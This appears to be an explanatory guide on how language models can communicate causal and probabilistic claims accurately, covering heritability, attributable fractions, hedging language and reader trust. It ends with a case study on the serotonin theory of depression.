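In a twin study, researchers compare identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. The usual estimate of a trait's heritability is twice the difference between the trait's correlation in identical twins and its correlation in fraternal twins. If those correlations are 0.6 and 0.4, the estimated heritability is 2 × 0.2, or 40%. This assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more similar than fraternal twins'. If parents treat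 identical twins more alike, the estimate may be too high.

In a DNA study, researchers read the genetic variants of many unrelated people and test whether those who share more variants are also more alike in the trait. Because these people didn't grow up in the same home, a shared home can't inflate the result. But the method misses variants that weren't measured, and people from the same region may share both variants and ways of life, which can skew the result.

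Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, applied this method to 347,630 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a British research database. They also made estimates from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the database. Across 34 traits, the DNA estimates averaged 88% of the estimates from relatives, but the match was much closer for some traits than others.

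| Trait | Heritability from DNA | Heritability from relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin level | 27% | 27% |
| BMI | 34% | 39% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 40% | 60% |
| Height | 71% | 88% |
| Length of telomeres (the caps on chromosomes) | 13% | 38% |

Researchers disagree about why twin and DNA estimates differ. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* suggests that the gap for BMI comes from genes acting in combination, which identical twins share in full. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* emphasises that close relatives also share surroundings, whose effects can be mistaken for heritability. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that both camps accept the study by Wainschtein and colleagues but disagree about what it settled. A writer doesn't have to pick a side. "Estimates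 run from about a third, using DNA, to about 70%, using twins" is accurate and shows readers that the question is open.

Heritability figures for a disease describe liability, an assumed scale of susceptibility on which people above some threshold become ill. "Type 2 diabetes is 40% heritable" therefore does not mean that genes caused 40% of cases. Calculating that share requires a different formula.

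### Attributable fractions

The *attributable fraction* is the proportion of cases in a population that would not have occurred without some exposure. Levin's formula, published in 1953, calculates it from the proportion of people exposed, p, and the relative risk, RR:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

If 30% of people have a diet that doubles their risk, p is 0.3 and RR is 2, so the fraction is 0.3/1.3, or 23%. In a group of 1,000 people, if the 700 without that diet have a 10% risk of the disease, 70 of them will get it. The other 300 have a 20% risk, which adds 60 cases. If nobody had that diet, there would be 100 cases instead of 130, or 23% fewer.

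If the poor diet spreads to 60% of the population, the fraction rises to 37.5%, although the diet is no more harmful to anyone who eats it. An attributable fraction therefore needs a place and a date, as heritability does. It also needs a comparison, because "due to diet" means little until the reader knows which alternative diet the researchers assumed. The formula treats the whole relative risk as causal, so the fraction will be wrong if confounding produced part of the link.

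In the example, people with the poor diet would halve their risk by changing it, and no one else would lower their risk by eating better. A reader who sees "23% of cases are due to diet" may wrongly think that eating better would cut their own risk by 23%.

Models can also misread the terminology. According to Columbia University's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, researchers have most often called this quantity "attributable risk" or "population attributable risk". But some textbooks use "attributable risk" for the difference between two risks, which is 10 percentage points in the example. A model that finds the term in a paper has to check which quantity the researchers calculated.

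### Why the fractions can add up to more than 100%

Rothman's *sufficient-cause model* explains why the attributable fractions for a disease need not add up to 100%. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions, called component causes, that inevitably produces the disease but would not be enough if any one of them were missing. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and they can share component causes.

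Suppose there are 100 cases of a disease. In 60 of them the sufficient cause was A together with B, in 20 it was A with C, and in 20 it was B with D.

| Component removed | Cases prevented |
|---|---|
| A | 60 + 20 = 80 |
| B | 60 + 20 = 80 |
| C | 20 |
| D | 20 |

The attributable fractions are 80%, 80%, 20% and 20%, which add up to 200% because every case needed two components and is counted twice. With more components per case, the total would be higher, and Rothman and Greenland point out that it has no upper limit. Removing both A and B would prevent all 100 cases, not 160. Removing B would prevent 80 cases if A were still present but only the remaining 20 if A had already been removed, so either figure could be accurate for a campaign against B.

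In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that up to 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and replied that far less than 40% was left over. The 40% estimate may well have been too high, but this argument couldn't show that because, as Rothman and Greenland explain, it works only if each case has a single cause.

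"Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology" gives invented rates for head and neck cancer: 1 case per 100,000 people a year among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If the differences are causal, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases in people who do both (75%) and drinking for 8 of the 12 (67%). A model should be able to report both figures without reducing them to make them add up to 100%.

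Percentages for separate causes that add up to exactly 100 are a warning sign. The split in the migraine reply, "60% genetic, 25% stress and 15% diet", could be right only if no attack ever needed two of those causes. Heritability and its remainder do add up to 100%, but only because they are shares of variance, which can't be added to shares of cases.

Rothman and Greenland argue that every disease is 100% genetic and 100% environmental, because every case has some component of each kind. They admit that this may seem stretched for someone killed by lightning. Their argument is a good reason not to ask how much of a disease is genetic, but a reader deciding what to change still needs to know how many cases would disappear if one particular thing were different.

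### Did the exposure cause this case?

Among people with an exposure, the fraction of cases in excess of what would have occurred without it is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. If the relative risk is 2, this fraction is 50%, but that does not necessarily mean there is a 50% chance that the exposure caused a particular patient's illness.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, show why that does not follow. They imagine soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and 18 would have done so without the radiation. The relative risk is 24/18, and the formula gives 25%.

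The radiation might have caused leukaemia in six of the 24 men and had no effect on the other 18. The chance that it contributed to a given case is then 25%. Alternatively, the radiation might have brought every leukaemia forward by five years. Without it, the six men who fell ill in the last five years of the study would still have been well when it ended, so there are again six extra cases. But the radiation contributed to all 24 cases, so the chance is 100%. Both possibilities produce the same data, so a larger study would not distinguish them. To do that, researchers would need to know how radiation leads to leukaemia.

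The formula does not count people who would have become ill anyway, but later. Greenland and Robins illustrate this with Americans born in 1860 who developed rabies. Rabies killed all of them, but it caused no excess deaths over the 120 years after infection, because they would all have died within that period anyway.

If the exposure never protects anyone, the chance that it contributed to a case is at least the fraction calculated from risks. The earlier estimate of four in five for irritable bowel syndrome in Isfahan is a minimum in this sense, because it counts only the infected patients who would otherwise have been free of the syndrome at five years. The infection may also have hastened some of the other cases.

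Courts have often overlooked the distinction between whether an agent can cause a disease and whether it did so in a particular person. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for US judges, separates the two questions and explains that epidemiology addresses the first. In a 1982 case about swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, a federal court reasoned that a relative risk above 2 meant a "greater than 50% chance" that vaccination had caused a given case (quoted with similar rulings in Schachtman Law, 2011). *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (Greenland, 1999) calls this inference one of the most common errors that expert witnesses make and notes that it has entered legislation. Language models were presumably trained on many of these rulings, so they can easily repeat the error.

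To describe how much an exposure contributes to a disease, a model could write, "Of 100 people with this exposure who have the disease, about 50 would not have it by now if they had not been exposed. Nobody can tell which 50, and the exposure may have brought the disease on earlier in others."

### When to give a number

A narrow margin of error is not enough to justify a precise figure. The standard error of the DNA estimate for height, which measures uncertainty due to sampling, is only 0.6 percentage points, but the estimate from relatives in the same database is 17 points higher. "Height is 70.9% genetic" would be falsely precise even though the figure comes from one of the largest studies of its kind. A better guide to how precise to be is how much the estimate changes when researchers use a different method or population.

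| What to give | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A rounded number | Sound methods agree, and the answer names the quantity and the population. | "Genetic differences explain about 27% of the variation in haemoglobin among British adults of European ancestry." |
| A range | Sound estimates differ, but the range still rules something out. | "Genetic differences explain roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in susceptibility to type 2 diabetes in that population." |
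| An order of magnitude | The effect is clearly large or small, but the exact figure depends on few cases or a rough comparison. | "Lung cancer killed these refinery workers roughly ten times as often as other men, or more." |
| No number | Nobody has measured the quantity, the estimates measure different things, or the quantity does not exist. | "Nobody can say what percentage of your migraine is genetic." |

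The refinery example comes from Hill's lecture. Sixteen deaths are too few to support a figure as exact as "16 times", but leaving out the size of the risk would hide how dangerous the refinery was. The two conflicting figures for irritable bowel syndrome after COVID-19 belong in the last row, because "between 0.17% and 12%" would look like a range of plausible values.

A figure can pass all these tests and still be the wrong one for the question. For example, someone deciding whether to eat less bacon needs an absolute risk rather than an attributable fraction.

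### The case against leaving numbers out

Moore and Shenk (2016) would drop heritability from public explanations because, they argue, it reveals nothing about what causes a trait and does enormous damage to public understanding. But readers who get no number still have opinions about how much genes matter. In *New literacy challenge for the twenty-first century*, Chapman, Likhanov and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 5,400 people, most of whom had attended or were attending university. On average, respondents underestimated the heritability of weight and school achievement and overestimated that of height and intelligence. About 30% thought that the genetic risk of autism or schizophrenia came from a single gene, and saying only that "genes play a role" would not correct them.

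Willoughby (2019) found that people's average estimates of the heritability of different traits correlated at 0.77 with published figures. Averages can be accurate even when many individual guesses are poor, but the result suggests that readers often have a fair idea of which traits are more heritable. They need more help understanding what a heritability percentage means.

Explaining the percentage helps, but many people still misread it. In *Evaluating the impact of a new educational tool*, researchers showed participants genetic risk scores for alcohol use disorder. In the control group, 85% understood that an above-average score meant an above-average risk, but 77% wrongly agreed that a score above the 75th percentile meant a more than 75% chance of developing the disorder. Across the scores tested, about 15% of the control group got this kind of question right, compared with about 30%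 of those who had received an explanation.

If readers will probably apply a percentage to themselves, a model shouldn't rely on a caveat to prevent the mistake. When the question is about someone's own risk, the model should give that risk where a good estimate exists and leave heritability out. When the question is about causes in general, the model can often describe the size of their effects without assigning percentages, as in "In most people with schizophrenia, many genes have each raised the risk a little." If the user asks for the heritability, the model should give it with the method and the population, and add that it doesn't limit how much of the disease people can prevent.

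## Choosing words that readers understand as intended

An answer that leaves out percentages has to express certainty in words, and people read the same word very differently. They use "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). The average hides a split, because some readers place the word near zero and others near 50%, as Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) note in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*

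The event also affects how people read the word. In experiments that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites, people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common and, among equally common events, when its consequences were severe. If a model writes that a brain tumour is a "possible" cause of headaches, the rarity of tumours will lower a reader's estimate and their severity will raise it, and the writer can't predict which effect will be stronger.

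"May" is ambiguous in causal claims. "Ibuprofen may cause stomach ulcers" means that it causes them in some people, which doctors have known for decades. "Chocolate may cause migraines" means that nobody knows whether it causes them in anyone. A model can avoid the ambiguity by writing "ibuprofen causes stomach ulcers in some people" and "nobody knows whether chocolate causes migraines."

Probability words also carry a positive or negative slant, as Dhami and Mandel explain in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*. "There is some chance that chocolate sets off attacks" and "It is doubtful that chocolate sets off attacks" could both describe a probability of 25%, but only the first sounds like a reason to stop eating it.

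### Printing numbers beside the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means more than 66% and "very likely" more than 90%, while "unlikely" means less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the authors meant in each. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the authors intended.

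*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants interpreted the IPCC's probability terms more accurately when the sentence itself gave the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their estimates then matched the official meaning 40% of the time, compared with 27% for participants who could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. The table did little good because participants opened it only about one time in eight.

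Wintle and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 924 people and sentences from US intelligence reports. They measured how far the probability range each reader gave a phrase overlapped with the official range. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. A link to a table, or a note that appeared when readers hovered over the phrase, helped much less. Publishing a glossary of what a chatbot means by "likely" would therefore probably have little effect on users.

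Changing the definitions can help as much as printing them. Budescu and his colleagues used the American responses to set new ranges for the four phrases, based on what people ordinarily mean by them, and then tested those ranges on British and Australian readers. About 40% of those readers' estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

For most open causal questions, though, there is no numerical estimate to report, so "possibly (20–40%)" would be falsely precise. The writer can instead give a reason with the hedge, as in "probably, because three large trials agree". These experiments tested ranges, not reasons, so it is only an assumption that giving a reason would also lead readers to interpret the hedge more similarly.

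### How models use the same words

When researchers ask models directly what such words mean, the models' answers are close to people's. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give each of 11 expressions a number from 0 to 100. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, though most of their numbers were slightly higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 in the human studies used for comparison.

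Using a word consistently is harder than defining it. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o answered science exam questions and said in words how certain it was. The researchers then calculated the number for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right.

| Phrase | Average human reading | Value that best fitted GPT-4o's answers |
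|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| very likely | 85% | 36% |
| likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| can | 57% | 36% |

On these questions, "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely". But the individual values are weak evidence. A zero for "likely" would mean that almost every answer containing it was wrong, so the model probably used the word rarely or only on questions it could not answer correctly. "Very likely" and "can" have identical values, which also suggests that there was little data. GPT-4o is an old model, and the result comes from one set of questions.

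The two studies are compatible because a model can accurately estimate that people read "likely" as about two in three and still use the word in answers that are right much less often. Asking the model to define "likely" won't reveal this problem, so developers have to compare its use of the word with an outside standard.

### "Linked to" and "causes"

Causal wording is a separate choice from probability wording, and models learn it partly from papers that overclaim. A cross-sectional study measures everything at one time, so it usually can't show which of two things came first. Yet the University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* reports that, on average, 46% of the 194,631 cross-sectional social science articles it analyzed used causal language in their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024.

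Those figures are counts of causal wording and do not measure whether the evidence supports each claim. Reviewers assessed this for the 50 health studies shared most on social media in 2015. They found the language too strong for the evidence in 34% of the papers and 48% of the media articles about them, according to *Position* (2024), which lists several such surveys. A model that repeats an abstract faithfully will often overstate the evidence.

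In the University of Pennsylvania experiments, people were more likely to believe that a finding was causal when the study's abstract used causal phrases. The effect was weaker when the abstract clearly labelled the study's design. A model can also describe the design in plain words: "The researchers questioned everyone once, so they can't tell whether the anxiety or the social media use came first."

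Replacing "causes" with "linked to" is not enough to signal doubt, because many readers don't distinguish between the two. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) reports an experiment at Arizona State University in which participants saw one of three claims about the painkiller Tylenol and autism, which were that it "causes" autism, that it "increases risk", or that there is "a mere link". People agreed with all three at similar rates, except that graduates were less likely to agree with "causes". Many participants probably already had a view on this topic, which may have mattered more to their answers than the wording did.

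Medical journals used to allow only associational wording for observational studies, but that is changing. In a BMJ editorial, Feeney, Islam and Kurth (2026) summarise new guidance that researchers should state explicitly whether their question is causal. This advice also suits chatbots, because readers learn more from "Researchers wanted to know whether skipping breakfast causes attacks, but this study could show only that the two occur together" than from "skipping breakfast is associated with attacks".

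Instructions also affect how causal a model's summary sounds. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* reports that models often made correlational findings sound more causal when researchers asked them to simplify a paper or explain its practical implications. With some other prompts, the summaries contained fewer causal overstatements than the abstracts.

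### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Writers sometimes leave out doubt because they fear that readers will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

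On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Across the four online experiments, the sentence lowered trust in the number by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's ratings vary) and trust in its source by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. In the fifth experiment, some readers of a live BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

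*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. Mentioning only "some uncertainty" could lower trust in both.

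That sentence is an empty hedge, since it would fit almost any estimate. The experiments are therefore better evidence against empty hedges than against admitting doubt. They do not show that giving a reason for the doubt would reduce trust less, because the sentences gave no reason and were about statistics rather than causes. Lower trust in a number is also sometimes appropriate, since a reader should rely less on a 17% that could be 10% or 34% than on a firm 17%.

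Small changes in hedging have little effect on how uncertain readers think a claim is. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure was no more uncertain than did readers who saw "116,000". When van der Bles and colleagues wrote that a figure could be higher or lower, it made little difference whether they said "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot". Readers probably don't notice the difference when a writer swaps "may" for "might" to show greater doubt.

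### What users do with a hedged AI answer

Whether people accept a chatbot's correct answers and reject its wrong ones matters more than how much they trust it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which phrases like "I'm not sure" made users less confident in an AI's answers and less likely to accept them. Hedging this way helps only if the hedged answers are wrong more often than the others. A model that hedges every answer will also discourage people from accepting the correct ones.

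Another experiment described there showed users a confidence score for each recommendation. They accepted high-confidence recommendations more often, but their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A reason may be more useful than a score in that situation. A 50-year-old who reads that "the only trial was in teenagers" can see why the result might not apply to them, which they couldn't learn from "60% confident".

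More specific signals of doubt can make readers less likely to check an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared signals on single words, on the relations an answer describes, and on the whole answer. Signals on single words made people agree with the AI more but did not help them find its errors. Signals on relations led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's account of its own uncertainty. A hedge on one causal claim is fairly similar to a signal on a relation, so readers may assume that someone has already checked the claim.

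Links to sources only partly solve this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one study in which access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers, and another in which citations raised trust even when the support was weak. Length can also mislead readers. Petridis and colleagues cite research in which longer explanations made users more confident whether or not the answer was right. Where possible, a model should therefore replace vague words with a better hedge instead of adding one, and tell readers which claim is worth checking.

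### A test for empty hedges

A writer can test a hedge by moving it to an unrelated question, preferably a settled one. If the hedge is still true there, readers can't learn from it that anything is unsettled. The hedges below come from possible answers about chocolate and migraine, but are applied to the question of whether smoking causes lung cancer.

| Hedge | Does it fit smoking and lung cancer? | Result |
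|---|---|---|
| "Many factors can play a role." | Yes | Empty |
| "The exact mechanism is not fully understood." | Yes, since some details are still unknown | Empty |
| "More research is needed." | Yes, since researchers always have more to study | Empty |
| "The few trials are small and disagree." | No, the evidence is large and consistent | Informative |
| "A craving for chocolate may be an early symptom of an attack." | No, it makes no sense there | Informative |

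The test applies to whole statements rather than single words. "Probably" can appear in an answer to any question, but it can still be informative if the writer uses it for some claims and not others.

A hedge can also pass the test but be false. "The few trials are small and disagree" is specific, but it would be wrong if a large trial came out last year. The test detects only vagueness, so the writer still has to check the evidence.

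### Four repairs

A language model might write, "Skipping breakfast has been linked to migraine, but the relationship is complex and more research is needed." The evidence in this example is invented.

The first fix is to attach the hedge to one claim: "People with migraine have more attacks on days when they skip breakfast, but it is unclear whether skipping it brings the attacks on." Only the cause is now in doubt, whereas the original sentence cast doubt on everything, including the association. GRADE's standard sentences also hedge each outcome separately.

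The next step is to give the reason for doubt: "A bad night's sleep could make someone skip breakfast and also bring on an attack, and the studies did not record sleep." Readers can then consider whether that reason applies to them. A woman who sleeps well and still has attacks when she skips breakfast has more reason to suspect that skipping it is the cause than a woman who sleeps badly, although her experience can't settle the question.

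The writer should then state the best-supported claim that is relevant to the person's problem, even if it concerns a different cause. For someone trying to have fewer headaches, that might be "Taking painkillers on too many days a month does make headaches more frequent."

Finally, it helps to say what finding would change the answer: "If people assigned by coin toss to eat breakfast had fewer attacks than those assigned to skip it, that would be good evidence that skipping it is a cause." Users will then know that a trial with that result would make the answer out of date, and that another diary study probably wouldn't. If a writer can't think of any such finding, either the question is about values or definitions, or the writer hasn't worked out what the doubt is.

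Applying all of these fixes to every claim would make an answer unreadable. They matter most for the claim that the user's decision depends on, and one sentence can often include two of them.

### Keeping evidence apart from advice

Advice can be firm even when the evidence is weak, as in Hill's example of the morning sickness drug. Suppose a few reports suggest that a herbal supplement damages the liver, and nobody has shown that it helps. "Stop taking it" is sensible advice because the user gives up no proven benefit. But a reader who sees only the advice may conclude that the supplement damages the liver.

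Medical authors often blur association and cause. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* found that 20% of 60 BMJ papers used causal wording inconsistently, for example by describing an association in one section and a cause in another. Some authors found only an association and then recommended acting on it. *Causal language jumps and non alignments* (2026) reports that jumps in causal language were common in diabetes guidelines. It says that authors should justify these jumps, though they are sometimes inevitable.

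A writer can keep the evidence and the advice apart by giving each its own sentence and its own reason. For the supplement, the writer could say, "A few people have had liver damage while taking this, but nobody knows whether the supplement caused it. I would stop taking it anyway, because it has no proven benefit." In "It may damage the liver, so stop taking it," the word "so" makes the advice seem to rest entirely on the evidence, and the firm advice makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

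Urgent advice can come before the evidence. Someone who describes a sudden headache that became the worst of their life within a minute needs to hear "Get emergency care now" before any discussion of causes. In less urgent cases, it helps if the model writes the evidence sentence before deciding on the advice, because models often become less cautious about causal claims when a user wants a plan.

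Here is a reply to the question "Should I give up chocolate to stop my migraines?" before revision:

"Migraine is a complex condition with many possible triggers. Chocolate has been linked to attacks, although more research is needed and everyone is different. You should therefore avoid chocolate completely, and it may also be advisable to limit other potential triggers."

And after:

"Nobody knows whether chocolate sets off migraine attacks. Many people notice an attack after eating it, but a craving for sweet food may be an early symptom, so the attack may have started before they ate the chocolate. The few trials are small and disagree. A large trial in which people couldn't tell whether they were eating chocolate could change this answer. It is much clearer that taking painkillers on too many days a month makes headaches more frequent. I would count those days first, and talk to a doctor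 if there are ten or more a month. You could also leave out chocolate for a month and keep a diary. I suggest that because it is easy and harmless, not because the evidence against chocolate is strong."

The first version hedges the evidence three times without saying what is in doubt, then gives an order that sounds as if the matter were settled. The second is about three times as long. To shorten it, the model could cut the sentence about the trials first, because the user can act on the rest without it. The sentence about painkillers should stay, since it may be the one that reduces her headaches.

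## Psychiatry: what causes depression

The 2026 editorial *Rethinking Serotonin in Depression* opens with a 22-year-old patient who asks whether a "chemical imbalance" explains her depression. People who ask a chatbot this usually want to know whether their serotonin is low. Serotonin is a neurotransmitter, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal each other, and the most widely prescribed antidepressants act on it.

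The editorial argues that if depression were a serotonin deficiency, doctors would measure serotonin before prescribing. This argument is weak because no routine test measures serotonin in a living brain. *Neurobiological mechanisms and brain network dysfunction in major depressive disorder* (2026) points out that blood levels are a poor guide to brain levels, so blood tests don't solve the problem. The lack of a test doesn't show whether depression is a serotonin deficiency, but it explains why the question has been so hard to settle.

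### How serotonin became the explanation

The idea came from the effects of two drugs. In the 1950s, researchers testing iproniazid against tuberculosis noticed that patients became euphoric, slept better and ate more, according to *How three different theories of depression converge at inflammation* (2025). Iproniazid blocks an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* (2026) reports that reserpine, which depletes these chemicals, brought on symptoms like those of depression.

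The British psychiatrist Alec Coppen proposed the serotonin version in 1967. In 1963, he and two colleagues had found that patients on drugs like iproniazid improved more if they also took tryptophan, which the body turns into serotonin. But Coppen warned that the drugs' effects might be unrelated to the cause of most patients' depression (Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, 2023, *Fifty years on*).

That warning had little influence on the marketing of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the antidepressants that became popular in the 1990s. *Serotonin's Role in Mental Health Is More Complex than We Thought* (Hlavinka, 2026) reports that serotonin deficiency became central to that marketing.

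### What the 2022 review found

*The serotonin theory of depression* (Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 studies, most of them systematic reviews or meta-analyses, on six lines of evidence. The transporter in this table is a protein that removes serotonin from the gap between nerve cells, so more transporter would mean less serotonin there.

| Line of evidence | Result | Reviewers' certainty |
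|---|---|---|
| Serotonin in blood and its breakdown product in spinal fluid | No association with depression. Lower blood serotonin went with antidepressant use. | Moderate, for no effect |
| 5-HT1A receptors, some of which restrain serotonin release | Mostly no difference, or fewer receptors in depression | Very low |
| The serotonin transporter | Somewhat less of it in some brain areas | Very low |
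| Lowering tryptophan for a few hours | No effect on mood in most healthy volunteers, but lower mood in small groups with a family history or past depression | Very low |
| A variant of the transporter gene | No association in the largest study, of 115,257 people | High, for no effect |
| The same variant combined with stress | No added risk in the two best studies | High, for no effect |

Moncrieff and colleagues concluded that there was no convincing evidence linking depression to lower serotonin levels or activity. They read the receptor and transporter results as hints of higher serotonin activity, but thought past antidepressant use might explain them.

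A model that quotes the last column needs to add that the reviewers used their own version of GRADE, with criteria such as sample size. Standard GRADE would give most of this evidence a starting rating of "low". The two "high" ratings concern one variant of one gene, so serotonin could still be involved in depression in many other ways.

### The reply and the authors' answer

Thirty-five researchers replied in *A leaky umbrella has little value* (Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues, 2023). They objected to the modified GRADE and argued that the review had misread the two most relevant kinds of evidence, tryptophan depletion and brain imaging.

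In a depletion experiment, people drink a mixture of amino acids without tryptophan, which lowers the tryptophan in their blood by about 80% within hours. In people who had recovered from depression and were off medication, mood fell by 1.9 standard deviations, or by 1.06 after one outlying study was removed. Moncrieff and colleagues include this result in their table, although the reply accuses them of omitting it. But in the text they write only that people diagnosed with depression had a "slightly greater" fall in mood than after a sham drink. "Slightly" is a poor description of an effect this large, even though the estimate is imprecise and comes from 97 people.

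On imaging, Jauhar and colleagues objected that fewer receptors or transporters need not mean more serotonin, because there might instead be fewer serotonin nerve cells. They also pointed out that 149 of the 364 patients in one transporter analysis had never taken antidepressants, so past treatment is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The reply cites another finding that the review left out, that people with depression have less tryptophan in their blood. Among those not taking medication, the difference is fairly large, at 0.84 standard deviations. But it could be a result of depression, which often reduces appetite, since tryptophan comes from food.

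*Contradictory responses to our review of serotonin and depression* (Moncrieff, 2023) argues that the review's conclusion would stand even if every criticism of the review were right. The depletion studies were old and included at most 180 people with depression, most of whom had taken antidepressants. Moncrieff says the real test is whether depletion causes depression in people who don't have it, and that everyone agrees it doesn't.

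That test shows that a brief fall in serotonin is not enough to cause depression. It doesn't rule out serotonin as a component cause in Rothman's sense, which would affect vulnerable people but not healthy volunteers. The depletion results fit that pattern, but they would also fit if earlier antidepressant treatment had made patients' brains sensitive to a fall in serotonin.

*A Comprehensive Review of Nutritional Influences on the Serotonergic System* (2025) describes a small experiment that makes it more likely that the depletion itself lowered mood. Among 20 recovered patients, a full dose of the mixture brought symptoms back temporarily, while a half dose largely did not. But all 20 had responded well to SSRIs, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of earlier treatment. Researchers would have to test people who had recovered without ever taking antidepressants to rule that out.

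### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study since then has settled the dispute. The largest new evidence is *Cortical 5-HT2A receptors in depression and suicide* (Chapman, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies on another serotonin receptor. In brain scans of 188 patients and 170 healthy people, tracers attached to fewer of these receptors in patients who were off antidepressants. The difference was about half a standard deviation in several brain areas. Studies of brains after death found almost no difference. The scans could mean that patients have fewer receptors or that more of their receptors are in an active state, and the reduction may develop over years of illness. The result therefore doesn't show that serotonin was low or that low serotonin came before the depression.

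A more direct study used a drug that makes nerve cells release serotonin, and found a smaller release in 17 people with depression than in healthy people. The publisher announced it under the headline *New support for a serotonin deficit in depression*. Hlavinka notes that many of the patients also had Parkinson's disease, which could have affected the result. A model that repeated the headline without mentioning the small sample or the Parkinson's disease would overstate the evidence.

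The two sides are now closer than the headlines suggest. Moncrieff (2025), in *Wishful thinking dressed up in scientific terminology*, accepts that it is "technically correct" to call changes in the serotonin system an open question, though only because nobody can prove a negative. Philip Cowen, who co-wrote the reply, told Hlavinka that serotonin probably plays a role in depression but isn't the main factor.

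### Three claims that people confuse

The public dispute mixed up three claims. The first, that low serotonin causes depression, has little support as a general explanation, and both sides reject the simple version of it.

The second claim is that serotonin is involved in some way. This remains open, partly because it is so vague that hardly any result could disprove it. Popular articles often replace the first claim with something equally vague. Jarrett (2026), in *Why we need to rethink what causes depression*, rightly calls the chemical imbalance idea a gross oversimplification, but writes that an overactive stress-response system "seems to play a role". A model should instead name the finding, such as the effect of depletion on people who have recovered.

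The third claim is that antidepressants work. Stone, Yaseen and colleagues (2022) tested this with data on more than 73,000 people from placebo-controlled trials submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. On a 52-point scale, people given a drug improved on average by less than two points more than people given a placebo. The benefit varied between people, and about 15 in 100 of those given a drug had a large improvement that they would not have had on a placebo.

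Jauhar and colleagues wrote that the success of SSRIs lends credibility to a role for serotonin, which is the inference Coppen had warned about. Moncrieff reasoned in the other direction, arguing that without a serotonin abnormality to correct, the drugs probably work by numbing emotions, or because patients realize from the side effects that they are on the real drug, which raises their hopes. Either explanation could be true, but doubts about serotonin are not evidence for either one. The trials measure how much better people do on the drugs, but not why.

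### Causes with better evidence

Twin studies put the heritability of depression, the share of variation in susceptibility that comes from genetic differences, at about 37%. *Epidemiology and Heritability of Major Depressive Disorder*, a Scottish family study of 20,198 people, estimated 28% to 44%. The estimate also depends on who takes part. *The Depression Network (DeNT) Study* (2004) cites over 70% for twins recruited through clinics.

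*Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) compared 688,808 people with depression and over 4 million without. Common variants accounted for 8.4% of the variation in susceptibility among people of European ancestry, and a score built from them accounted for up to 5.8%. Between one person with depression and one without, the person with depression would have the higher score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is therefore of little use for explaining one person's illness, and it didn't predict depression in the largest group of African ancestry.

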